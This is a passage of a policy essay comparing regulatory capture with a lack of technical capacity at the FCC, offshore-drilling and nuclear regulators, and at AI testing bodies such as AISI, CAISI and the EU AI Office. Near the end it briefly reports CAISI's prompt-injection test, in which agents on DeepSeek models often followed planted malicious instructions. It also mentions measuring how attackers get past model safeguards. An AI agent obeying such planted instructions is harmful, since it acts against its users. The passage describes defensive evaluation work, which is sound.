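In February 1957 the FCC ordered AT&T to allow harmless devices. AT&T filed a new tariff that still banned equipment connecting its network to other systems, and the FCC let it take effect. Two years later a Texas inventor, Thomas Carter, began selling the Carterfone, a cradle that held a telephone handset and passed speech between it and a two-way radio without a wire. AT&T told customers that the tariff prohibited it. Carter sued under antitrust law, and the court sent the technical questions to the FCC because of the agency's expertise.

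The FCC examiner who heard the evidence found that the Carterfone did the telephone system no material harm. AT&T also argued that it needed to control every part of the network to be responsible for the whole, and that independent manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC ruled in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) that AT&T had not shown any need to ban harmless devices. AT&T could set reasonable technical standards, and manufacturers would have to keep up with them. The FCC struck down the ban for all harmless devices and held that it had been unlawful from the start.

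The main change since 1955 was that the burden of proof moved to AT&T. Temin credits Bernard Strassburg, the head of the FCC bureau responsible for telephone companies, who insisted that AT&T explain exactly how a device would damage the network before the FCC would prohibit it. The California Supreme Court later read the Carterfone decision similarly, as meaning that showing a device might cause harm is not enough to ban it. This approach suits an agency with few engineers because it makes the company that has the information produce it. It would be riskier for a product that could cause a disaster before anyone had proof of the danger.

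### What outside engineers changed

AT&T responded with new tariffs that let customers connect their own equipment, but electrical connections had to go through an AT&T device. Equipment that sent control signals into the network, such as an ordinary dial telephone, still had to come from the telephone company. The FCC let these tariffs take effect in January 1969 without approving them, and left the technical questions to informal conferences with the telephone industry, manufacturers and users. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented in the FCC's *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968), warning that ordinary customers would have no effective voice in "closed-door sessions". He thought the Carterfone case had shown that formal hearings were an excellent way to test technical claims.

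By then the FCC clearly lacked technical capacity. When 55 companies responded to its inquiry into computers and communications, Strassburg's bureau had neither the resources nor the expertise to analyze the responses, according to the website History of Computer Communications, so it hired the Stanford Research Institute to help. For the dispute over connections, the FCC turned to the National Academy of Sciences.

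The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) found that uncontrolled connections would harm the network, as AT&T claimed, and that AT&T's limits on the signals that customers' equipment could send had a sound technical basis. But the panel also concluded that engineers of ordinary competence could understand the risks and guard against them. Either AT&T's protective devices or a properly enforced programme of standards and certification would work, so there was no technical reason for AT&T to be the only supplier of protection.

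The panel included an assistant vice president of AT&T and a vice president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, so it was not independent of the industry. But it also included people from Xerox, a railway and computer companies, who had reasons to want easier connections. The papers that organizations wrote for the panel made up most of the existing literature on the subject, which suggests that outsiders had been able to read little about it before.

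The argument over the data continued in 1973, when a study of 1,523 equipment problems, based on AT&T data, concluded that customers' own equipment had made telephone service worse. According to History of Computer Communications, the FCC reported five weeks later that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. A count of faults in customers' equipment can't show that it performs worse than AT&T's unless the fault rates for both are compared.

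In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration scheme for telephone equipment. If a manufacturer showed through tests that its product met published limits, customers could plug it in without an AT&T device. The courts upheld the scheme after a challenge led by North Carolina. A lack of capacity fits the FCC's conduct from 1968 to 1975 better than capture does, because the agency ruled against AT&T's commercial interest once it had outside advice and had examined the data for itself.

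### One served home in a block of 50

From 2013 the FCC's Form 477 required internet providers to list the census blocks, the smallest areas in US census statistics, where they offered service. A block counted as served if a provider could serve even one location in it. If only one home in a block of 50 could get service, the official figures would count all 50 as served, and the other 49 could miss out on any subsidy reserved for unserved blocks.

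If nine blocks of 50 homes have full service and only one of the 50 homes in a neighbouring tenth block can get it, the official figure for all ten blocks is 100 per cent. The true figure is 451 homes out of 500, or 90.2 per cent. The provider has filled in the form correctly, but the FCC can't correct the total because providers don't have to report on the form how many homes in each block could get service.

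Two outside estimates suggested that the FCC had greatly overstated national broadband coverage, though they are too far apart to give a precise error. BroadbandNow's *FCC Reports Broadband Unavailable to 21.3 Million Americans* (2020) estimated that the true number was 42 million. BroadbandNow, a commercial comparison site, had checked addresses where providers supposedly offered service and found none in 22 per cent of the checks on houses and 19 per cent of those on apartments. IEEE ComSoc reported that LightBox, which sells location data, later counted 60 million "unconnected" people, when the FCC's figure had fallen to 14.5 million. LightBox's number may include people who could have bought service but didn't, and a mapping company gains if people distrust the official maps.

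The carriers had better information than they gave the FCC. *Red is Sus* (Nabi, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research that used the address-lookup tools on providers' websites, and notes that these tools appear to give customers answers that differ from the regulatory filings.

### A better map with the same source

The Broadband DATA Act of 2020 required the FCC to map coverage by individual location, let the public challenge providers' claims, and run its own checks and audits. The new map appeared in November 2022. In the block of 50 homes, it should show one served and 49 unserved. Each state's share of a federal broadband programme worth about $42 billion depends partly on how many of its locations the map shows as unserved.

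The FCC's coverage map is accurate only if providers report accurately. Providers still supply the coverage data, choose their own methods for deciding what they can serve, and may claim any building they could connect within ten business days. They can also gain from overstating their coverage, since a home that the map shows as served may not qualify for a subsidy that would pay a competitor to build there. Nabi and colleagues report that Jefferson County Cable exaggerated its coverage for this reason, and the FCC fined it.

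A provider has 60 days to concede or dispute a challenge. If it disputes the claim, the two sides have another 60 days to reach agreement, and the FCC then has 90 days to decide. Challenges to the first version of the map ended as follows:

| Outcome | Locations | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider conceded | 1,408,171 | 39% |
| Provider conceded that service had changed | 814,432 | 22% |
| FCC accepted the challenge | 276,409 | 8% |
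| Challenger withdrew | 533,494 | 15% |
| FCC rejected the challenge | 590,976 | 16% |

Challengers succeeded at 69 per cent of the disputed locations. This figure doesn't measure the map's overall error rate, because people mostly challenge claims they already doubt, and ten states accounted for about 90 per cent of the challenges. Some providers that conceded a change in service maintained that their original reports had been accurate when filed. Still, NTCA, an association of rural broadband providers, called the large number of concessions a "red flag" (in Light Reading), because providers were correcting false claims only after someone else caught them.

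Challengers won only 32 per cent of the disputes that the FCC had to decide. Providers had presumably conceded many of the clearest errors by then, but the rules also make it hard to challenge many locations at once. A local government must supply evidence for each location, and speed tests aren't enough to start a challenge. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, reports in *Broadband Deployment* (2026) that one organization gave up on a bulk challenge because it could not use the coverage data it already had. The FCC agreed in August 2026 to work with smaller communities and providers on these difficulties.

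The FCC's May 2026 order, *Establishing the Digital Opportunity Data Collection*, lets agency staff amend or remove coverage claims that fail an audit, without waiting for the provider to correct them. But it declines to require more supporting data in satellite companies' regular filings, although those companies report service at over 99.7 per cent of locations. The FCC also asked for comments on making it easier for providers to restore lost coverage claims. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, had suggested restoring claims automatically when they cover less than 2 per cent of the locations a provider reports in a state. Under that proposal, a provider claiming 500,000 homes in a state could restore almost 10,000 of them without new evidence.

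Independent checks have become cheaper. *The Efficacy of the Connect America Fund* (2024) used software to enter addresses into providers' websites, as a customer would, in areas where the government had subsidized service. It covered only one subsidy programme, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the whole map. Studies using the same software have found significant gaps between what providers report and what they offer, according to *Enabling Data-Driven Policymaking Using Broadband-Plan Querying Tool (BQT+)* (2025). Nabi and colleagues trained a model on past challenges and public speed tests to find claims that are probably false, and it flagged Jefferson County Cable's claims. The FCC could use such a model to choose which providers to audit. To estimate the map's overall error rate, it would also need to test a random sample of claimed addresses.

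Lack of capacity, made worse by a crude measure, explains the old maps better than capture does. Many providers filled in the form correctly, although Jefferson County Cable's later conduct was deliberate. The industry also did more than defend vague maps. USTelecom's *Mapping the Broadband Gap* describes a pilot of the building-by-building list that the trade association led. The FCC's decision on restoring coverage will be a better test of capture. If the agency restores providers' disproved coverage claims without new evidence, and homes lose subsidies as a result, that would support a finding of weak capture.

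### The 2017 net-neutrality comments

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for faster delivery. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

The industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, at about 50 cents each. Its members included AT&T, CenturyLink, Charter and Comcast, according to Common Dreams (2021), and three of the country's largest broadband companies provided most of the money. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of them invented the responses. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies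 knew about the fraud, Next TV reported. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million.

Even more fake comments supported the rules. A 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million, and another 1.6 million came from an unknown source, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The side with more fake comments lost, which is some evidence that the totals did not decide the outcome. The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, had voted against the rules when the agency adopted them in 2015, so the repeal would probably have gone ahead without the campaign.

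The fake comments are therefore poor evidence that the industry captured the FCC, although they show that the industry could buy the appearance of public support. The FCC failed mainly for lack of capacity, since it accepted comments without reliably checking that the named senders had written them. To learn what the public thought, an official would have had to find about 4 million genuine comments among 22 million.

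## Energy: safety rules written with the operators

The FCC relied on telephone and internet companies for facts, but the agencies responsible for the safety of offshore drilling and nuclear power also relied on industry to write some of the rules. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 and the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011, official investigators questioned staff and read internal documents, so how those rules worked is unusually well documented.

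### A safety agency that sold the drilling rights

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed to keep oil and gas out, and the crew had misread a pressure test that showed the leak.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, regulated offshore drilling. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of their revenue. This second role gave MMS a financial incentive to promote drilling, in tension with its duty to keep drilling safe, according to the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling.

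MMS also lacked people who could judge a deepwater well. A single engineer in its New Orleans office reviewed several hundred permit applications a year, 25 to 30 per cent of the total for the Gulf. In April 2010 MMS approved three applications in which BP said it would cement the last section of pipe with 150 cubic feet of cement (about 26 barrels), which would have been far too little to meet MMS's own rule. BP actually planned to pump 60 barrels.

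BP then asked to set a cement plug 2,000 feet deeper than the rules normally allowed. It explained why in 40 words, and MMS agreed in less than 90 minutes. The official responsible later admitted to having no training in the equipment BP had cited to justify the request. Other MMS staff noticed risks in the well's design but did not suggest changes, because they thought their job was only to check compliance with specific rules. One worried about being blamed if a suggestion caused problems.

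### An inspection rule that nobody checked

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's main trade association, writes technical standards that companies use around the world. The Interior Department had long turned these standards into regulations. One of them, Recommended Practice 53, covered blowout preventers, the stacks of valves and blades on the seabed that are meant to seal a well in an emergency. In it, API recommended that companies take each preventer apart and inspect it every three to five years, as the manufacturer also advised. MMS made this compulsory by citing that paragraph of the standard in its own rules.

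The main parts of the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer had last been certified in December 2000. The next inspection was due by December 2005 at the latest. In September 2009, BP's auditors noted that parts were overdue. The rig cost BP about $533,000 a day, so a 30-day stop would have cost about $16 million in rig time.

MMS inspectors visited the rig on 1 April 2010, less than three weeks before the blowout, and did not mention the overdue inspection. Their checklist, which they regarded as complete, had no entry for this rule. An agency can adopt an industry standard with one line of text, but to enforce it someone has to read the standard and work out what inspectors should look for, which apparently no one at MMS did.

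The blowout preventer failed to seal the well, but the missed inspection may not have been the reason. Forensic engineers later found that the drill pipe had buckled and lay partly outside the reach of the blades, a problem that a routine inspection would not have fixed.

MMS had almost no cementing standard to enforce. It did not require BP to test the cement mixture or report any results, although some of the contractor Halliburton's tests had shown that the mixture was unstable. Nor did it require the pressure test that the crew misread. MMS had known for years that cementing was dangerous. In August 2000 it raised concerns with an API working group about oil and gas escaping around the outside of well casings. The National Commission's chief counsel notes that such flows, associated with cementing, accounted for 19 of 34 losses of well control in US federal waters between 1992 and 2002.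 The group eventually produced two standards, one of which is dated May 2010, the month after the blowout.

An earlier standard might not have prevented the accident, because the oil probably came up inside the casing. But by leaving the problem to API, MMS also let the industry decide how long a solution would take.

### The same association as author and lobbyist

The National Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) acknowledges that API had real technical expertise. But API was also the industry's main lobbyist, and it regularly resisted rules that would raise costs. An industry representative told the commission that API's safety proposals increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a standard that almost every operator could already meet. Interior based its own rules on API's standards, so weaknesses in those standards carried over into federal regulation.

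The clearest example is a rule on safety management. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in the North Sea in 1988, Britain began requiring each operator to show how it would identify and control its own hazards. API had a similar recommended practice, RP 75, but for years it led the effort to stop MMS from making such a system compulsory. Interior finally made one compulsory in October 2010, after the blowout, by adopting API's own document.

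Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died at more than four times the rate per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. This gap suggests that regulation and company culture contributed to the difference in deaths. It is weaker evidence about blowouts, since most offshore deaths have other causes.

Carrigan argues in *Reform in Real Time* that another reason for MMS's leniency was that elected leaders wanted it. Congress had passed laws to encourage deepwater drilling since 1995. MMS staff testified at 22 hearings that dealt with regulation between 1982 and 1995, but at only one between 1996 and 2009.

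The failures over cement and inspection seem to reflect mostly a lack of technical capacity. The long delay in making safety management compulsory is more likely an example of weak capture, because API is on record opposing the requirement, and safety management stayed voluntary while that opposition lasted. The best-known gift scandal at MMS involved the royalty programme, and the commission's investigators found no evidence that ethical lapses contributed to the blowout.

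### Fukushima and the 15.7-metre estimate

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup equipment. Three reactors melted down. The plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

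The four oldest reactors stood 10 metres above sea level, and the pumps that drew in seawater for cooling stood at about 4 metres. TEPCO's estimates of the highest likely tsunami changed several times:

| Date | Height above sea level | What TEPCO did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1966 | 3.1 metres | Used this figure to apply for its licence |
| 2002 | 5.7 metres | Made small changes to protect the pumps |
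| 2008 | Up to 15.7 metres | Asked for more research and built no new defences |
| 2009 | 6.1 metres | Made further small changes to the pumps |
| 7 March 2011 | Up to 15.7 metres | Told NISA about the 2008 estimate |
| 11 March 2011 | About 14 to 15 metres | The actual flood around the four oldest reactors |

The 2002 and 2009 figures came from a method published by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. Power-company employees held many seats on the committee that wrote it, and the companies paid for the research. The method relied on historical earthquake records, which included no very large earthquake directly off Fukushima. In July 2002, however, a government earthquake panel warned that one could occur anywhere along that stretch of the ocean trench. When TEPCO's engineers modelled such an earthquake in 2008, they calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres.

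The Japanese parliament appointed a commission that interviewed more than 1,000 people, according to Mother Jones' *Fukushima a "Manmade" Nuclear Betrayal* (2012). The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (July 2012) found that by 2006 both NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami above ground level could cut all power to the plant. It also found that NISA knew TEPCO had done nothing to prepare for this, but gave the company no specific instructions.

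Regulators also let operators delay or avoid new safety requirements. In 2006 regulators told operators to recheck their plants against stricter guidelines on earthquakes and tsunamis. TEPCO was due to finish in 2009 but privately moved its target to 2016, and NISA did not hold it to the original date. In the early 1990s, regulators considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all power, decided it was unnecessary, and asked the operators to draft the reasons. The operators also lobbied against compulsory measures for severe accidents, partly because they feared new rules would help people suing to close existing plants.

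Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports the commission's conclusion that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture". The commission thought the operators' greater expertise had in effect reversed the roles of regulator and regulated company. It blamed organizations and the regulatory system more than any individual's competence.

This is stronger evidence of capture than the American inquiry found, because regulators asked the companies to supply the justification for a decision that favoured them. It is less certain that TEPCO should have acted on the 15.7-metre figure at once. In 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives for criminal negligence, after lower courts doubted that the estimate was reliable enough to require shutting the plant. But a criminal court needs more certainty than a safety regulator.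 If NISA had received the estimate in 2008, it could have asked for watertight doors and generators on higher ground while the research continued.

The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, survived a tsunami of about 13 metres because its operator had chosen a site nearly 15 metres above sea level, well above what the early estimates required. So an operator could judge the risk better than the regulator and act on that judgment, but the regulator had no way to make sure the others did the same.

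### Separating safety from promotion

The usual remedy for an agency with conflicting mandates is to split it. The United States did this in nuclear power long before either accident. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear energy until Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and another agency took over research and promotion.

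The split did not change attitudes quickly. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. The NRC then tightened its rules, and the industry set up its own peer review system. No US power reactor has melted down since, though it is hard to say how much the split contributed.

Recent changes have brought back some of the promotional purpose. A 2024 law required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered it to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. The next month Trump dismissed one of its commissioners. Deadlines can reduce waste, and these changes came from elected leaders, so they are not good evidence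 of industry capture. But they make it harder for an NRC engineer to ask for another six months to check a company's claim.

Offshore, the Obama administration divided MMS into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. Carrigan argues that this changed little in practice. Revenue staff already worked separately, in Colorado, while leasing and safety overlapped so much that their staff still had to cooperate closely. The accident record can't show whether the reforms made drilling safer. If a disaster of this size happened on average once every 30 years and the reforms had no effect, there would still be a 59 per cent chance of going 16 years without one.

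In July 2026 the Interior Department recombined the leasing and safety bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration. Democrats and environmentalists said this reversed key reforms (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026), and senior lawmakers had already asked for an investigation (Northey and Stevenson, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). If Carrigan is right, the merger may also change little from day to day. Its main danger is that the head of safety no longer has a separate agency from which to object to a lease or a relaxed rule.

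The new agency soon faced other questions about its independence. In August the department proposed to ease safety requirements for Arctic drilling, its second attempt to do so under Trump (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). Later that month the agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, announced he was leaving for Halliburton, which had cemented the Macondo well (Patteson, 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*).

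### Japan's new regulator

Japan went further than the United States. In September 2012 it replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. A "no return" rule generally bars NRA staff from going back to ministries that promote nuclear power, so they have less reason to avoid annoying former colleagues at the economy ministry. However, the rule doesn't stop the NRA from hiring people from that ministry, and some of its most senior officials came from there.

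The NRA has been much stricter than NISA was. It made existing reactors meet new standards before they could restart, and by early 2026 only about 15 of the 54 that Japan had before the accident had restarted. It barred TEPCO from running its largest plant from 2021 until the end of 2023 because of security failures. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. A captured agency would be unlikely to impose such costs on operators.

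The separation has weakened in one respect. In 2023 parliament moved the 60-year limit on a reactor's operating life from the NRA's law to one administered by the economy ministry. It also allowed operators to exclude some years of shutdown from the 60. One of the five NRA commissioners voted against the authority's accompanying plan for inspecting older reactors.

Despite its independence, the NRA still relied on utilities for information. In January 2026 the utility Chubu Electric disclosed that it might have selected earthquake data improperly when it applied to restart its Hamaoka plant. The NRA stopped its review, but it had started asking questions only after an outside tip. A company can show a regulator only some of its test results, however independent the regulator's staff are.

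### More inspectors

Before the blowout, MMS had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf, but extra inspectors using the 2010 checklist would also have missed the overdue preventer. MMS's successors got more money and hired more people, but the GAO concluded in 2016 that the safety bureau was still using outdated policies from before the accident and had not fixed weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

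The NRC goes further by stationing at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant and moving them after at most seven years, so they don't grow too close to the staff. This helps, but it doesn't protect against decisions made higher up in the agency. In 2001 the NRC wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year to check for cracks, but let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the delay.

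### When the operators know more

The best argument for using industry standards is that the operators' engineers often know more than the government's. The MMS official who approved BP's plug could not have written a better rule. API's interval for inspecting blowout preventers was sensible, and one of the government's main improvements after the accident was adopting more of API's standards. Carrigan lists two, one on safety management and one on keeping oil and gas from escaping during well construction. Rules written entirely by regulators might have come later and been worse.

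These standards were unsafe to rely on because no one outside the industry could tell where they were weak. Suppose 20 companies write a standard by consensus, and 15 could manage an inspection every three years while the other 5 need five years. The group will probably settle on five. That may be a reasonable compromise, but a regulator who sees only the final number won't know that most of the industry could have done better. Committees that write AI standards can produce the same result. The final text also doesn't show which hazards the group left out. The Japanese engineers' method, for example, left out large earthquakes with no historical precedent.

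*Changing Business as Usual* cited aviation as a good example of industry and government sharing experts, because the FAA lets some Boeing employees approve technical data on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators concluded that the FAA had delegated too much authority without enough oversight. The arrangement had worked well for decades, partly because airlines and manufacturers lose customers when planes crash. But that incentive is weaker when a company can persuade itself that a particular risk is small, and the regulator then needs someone who can check the company's reasoning.

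An agency that adopts an industry standard should at least ask the committee which stricter options it rejected and why. It should also set a date after which it will write its own rule if the industry hasn't produced one. MMS could have found the overdue work on 1 April 2010 if it had spent even a few hours adding the blowout preventer inspection to the checklist.

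## Building technical capacity inside government

Checking a company's claims about a new AI model takes specialists, computers and access to the model itself, and no government can do that for every claim. A regulator therefore has to choose which facts it needs to establish independently of the company, and how.

### Matching facts to routes

The regulator should start by listing the decisions it will have to make. For each one, it names the fact that could change the outcome and that only companies hold. Then it chooses whether to measure that fact itself, compel companies to supply it or obtain it from independent researchers. An agency that hires experts before making this list may end up testing whatever those experts already know how to test. For a regulator of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, the list might begin like this:

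| Decision | Fact that only the developer holds | Route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a new model's safeguards are good enough for release | How often skilled attackers can get past them | Measure |
| Whether to act after an incident | What the model did, and when staff noticed | Compel |
| Whether to restrict a company's internal use of a model | What the company's own AI agents can access and change | Compel, then inspect |
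| Whether a safety test predicts real harm | How test results compare with later misuse | Compel the data, then share it with researchers |

Measurement works best for facts that the agency can reproduce once it has the product, especially when the company has the most to lose from the result. In the earlier example, a drone maker shows three passed tests and may be hiding seven others, so the regulator should put the chance that the drone is safe at 44 per cent. If the drone then passes three of the regulator's own tests, the chance rises to 82 per cent. Without the maker's report, the same three passes would have raised it to 85 per cent, so the report did not strengthen the case that the drone is safe.

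Measuring what an AI model can do requires both engineers who can design tests and enough computing power to run the model thousands of times. Evaluators often also need a version that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so they can tell whether the model lacks a skill or was trained not to use it. Tests that have the model attack computers need an isolated network, and tests involving weapons may need a classified facility.

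Legal compulsion is a better way to get facts that are in a company's records. It takes more lawyers and fewer engineers, though someone has to know what to ask for. The statute should let the agency demand documents, interview staff, set deadlines and punish false answers. It should also let the agency require companies to keep particular records, because otherwise a company can truthfully reply that it never measured something. In the United States, an agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more companies generally also needs approval from the White House budget office.

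A duty to report technical information to the government is much harder to remove if Congress writes it into a statute than if a president imposes it by executive order. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used an executive order, based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, to require AI developers to report large training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

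Independent researchers are most useful when the agency doesn't yet know what to look for. They need computing power, access to models and legal protection if their tests break a company's terms of service. According to Kelley's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026), the US National Science Foundation is setting up a centre to widen researchers' access to computing. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted 29 to 0 in June 2026 to put a shared national research facility for AI into law. But a regulator can't order a university to answer a question within days, so independent research is poorly suited to urgent decisions about releases.

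Agencies can also borrow expertise temporarily. In a regulatory sandbox, for example, a company tests a product under supervision and with relaxed rules, and officials learn by watching. Von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, warns that such schemes may increase an agency's dependence on industry if they replace its own experts, and that the agency may lose the knowledge when the scheme ends.

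### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, partly so that legislators would not have to depend on the executive branch and interested companies for technical advice. The office opened in 1974 and produced about 750 studies. By the time it closed, it had around 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million a year, or roughly $45 million in today's money.

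A board of 12 legislators, split equally between the parties, approved the major studies by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Each study had an advisory panel that usually included people from industry, but OTA's staff wrote the report and were responsible for its contents. Companies could therefore correct errors and argue their case without controlling the text. The reports usually set out several policy options and did not recommend one.

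OTA's major studies often took 18 months or more, too long for many bills. The office had also lost the trust of some Republicans, particularly after a 1984 paper that doubted whether President Ronald Reagan's planned missile defence could work. When Republicans took control of Congress in 1995 and promised to shrink the government, they began with Congress itself. They stopped OTA's funding, which saved about 1 per cent of the legislative budget, and the office closed that September. The House also cut its committee staff by a third. There is little sign that any industry engineered the closure, but it left legislators with fewer people who could question an industry's technical claims. The 1972 law is still in force, so Congress could reopen OTA by funding it again.

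The GAO has since taken over part of this work. It began doing technology assessments as a trial in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019, which grew from about 50 people to more than 100 within a few years. The team writes long assessments and two-page briefings, and helps with audits of federal programmes. But the GAO's legal rights to information mostly cover government agencies, so while it can tell Congress whether the FCC checked its broadband map, it can't make an AI developer hand over a model.

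### Three public testers of AI

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, is the best-resourced government body that tests advanced AI. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has more than 100 technical staff. DSIT reports that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

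Developers give the AI Security Institute (AISI) access to models before release, but no law requires them to. In a typical test, evaluators give a model tasks such as breaking into a simulated network, let it try each task many times, and compare the results with those of earlier models or human experts. In a recent study, AISI compared the hacking skills of closed models, which are available only through the developer, with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and AISI could test without permission. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. This gives a regulator an idea of how much time it could gain by restricting a closed model.

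AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Trump administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test major models before and after release, again voluntarily.

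In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of American models with several from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one test, CAISI planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read while doing a task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American models. The finding is useful to anyone choosing a model, but publishing it did not put CAISI's access at risk, because DeepSeek's models were free to download.

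The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff, but only some worked on safety testing. It set aside about €9 million to buy technical help with evaluations.

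A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the Office and can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model. Members must be independent of AI developers. This was a change from the EU's earlier expert group on AI ethics, which had only 4 ethicists among its 52 members and, von Knebel writes, drew complaints about industry's influence. The Office has a much shorter public record of testing than AISI. In 2025 it joined Britain, Singapore, Japan and others in testing whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The exercise was mainly meant to compare testing methods, so it offers little evidence of how the Office would handle a developer that resisted.

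### Access that depends on goodwill

AISI's voluntary arrangement broke down in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, and Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration then reversed its request (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). AISI got its access back after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

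The episode proves that a tester can lose voluntary access overnight, but not that AISI has softened its findings to please developers, since the pressure came from a government and was unrelated to anything AISI had published. Still, a tester that relies on voluntary access has a reason to avoid upsetting developers, even if no company ever threatens it. Suppose it expects to test ten more models from a developer and values each test at 1 point, while publishing a damaging finding now is worth 3 points. It would do better to keep quiet if it thought publishing carried more than a 30 per cent risk of losing all ten tests.

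Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. This is only weak evidence of independence, because developers usually want to hear about faults they can fix in private. AISI would provide stronger evidence by publishing a finding that a developer had tried to suppress, such as a conclusion that a model was too dangerous to release. An outsider could also check whether AISI's reports are less critical of models that developers shared as a favour than of models it could download.

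Ministers have increased AISI's funding but not its powers. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A new biosecurity laboratory, separate from AISI, will receive up to £200 million of model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Free credits make a public laboratory cheaper to run, but the companies can withdraw them.

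Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access and do more to support Britain's market for private AI testing, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. That might make AISI less dependent on developers, but it would also give AISI an industry to promote. The oil-drilling and nuclear agencies showed how a promotional role can interfere with safety work, so if ministers choose this course, they should leave the commercial side to another body.

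### Reports that the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act take the opposite approach to AISI's. They place similar publication and reporting duties on the largest frontier developers, as Ramzanali and Lenhart explain. SB 53 also requires developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, generally gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, much less than California's usual deadline.

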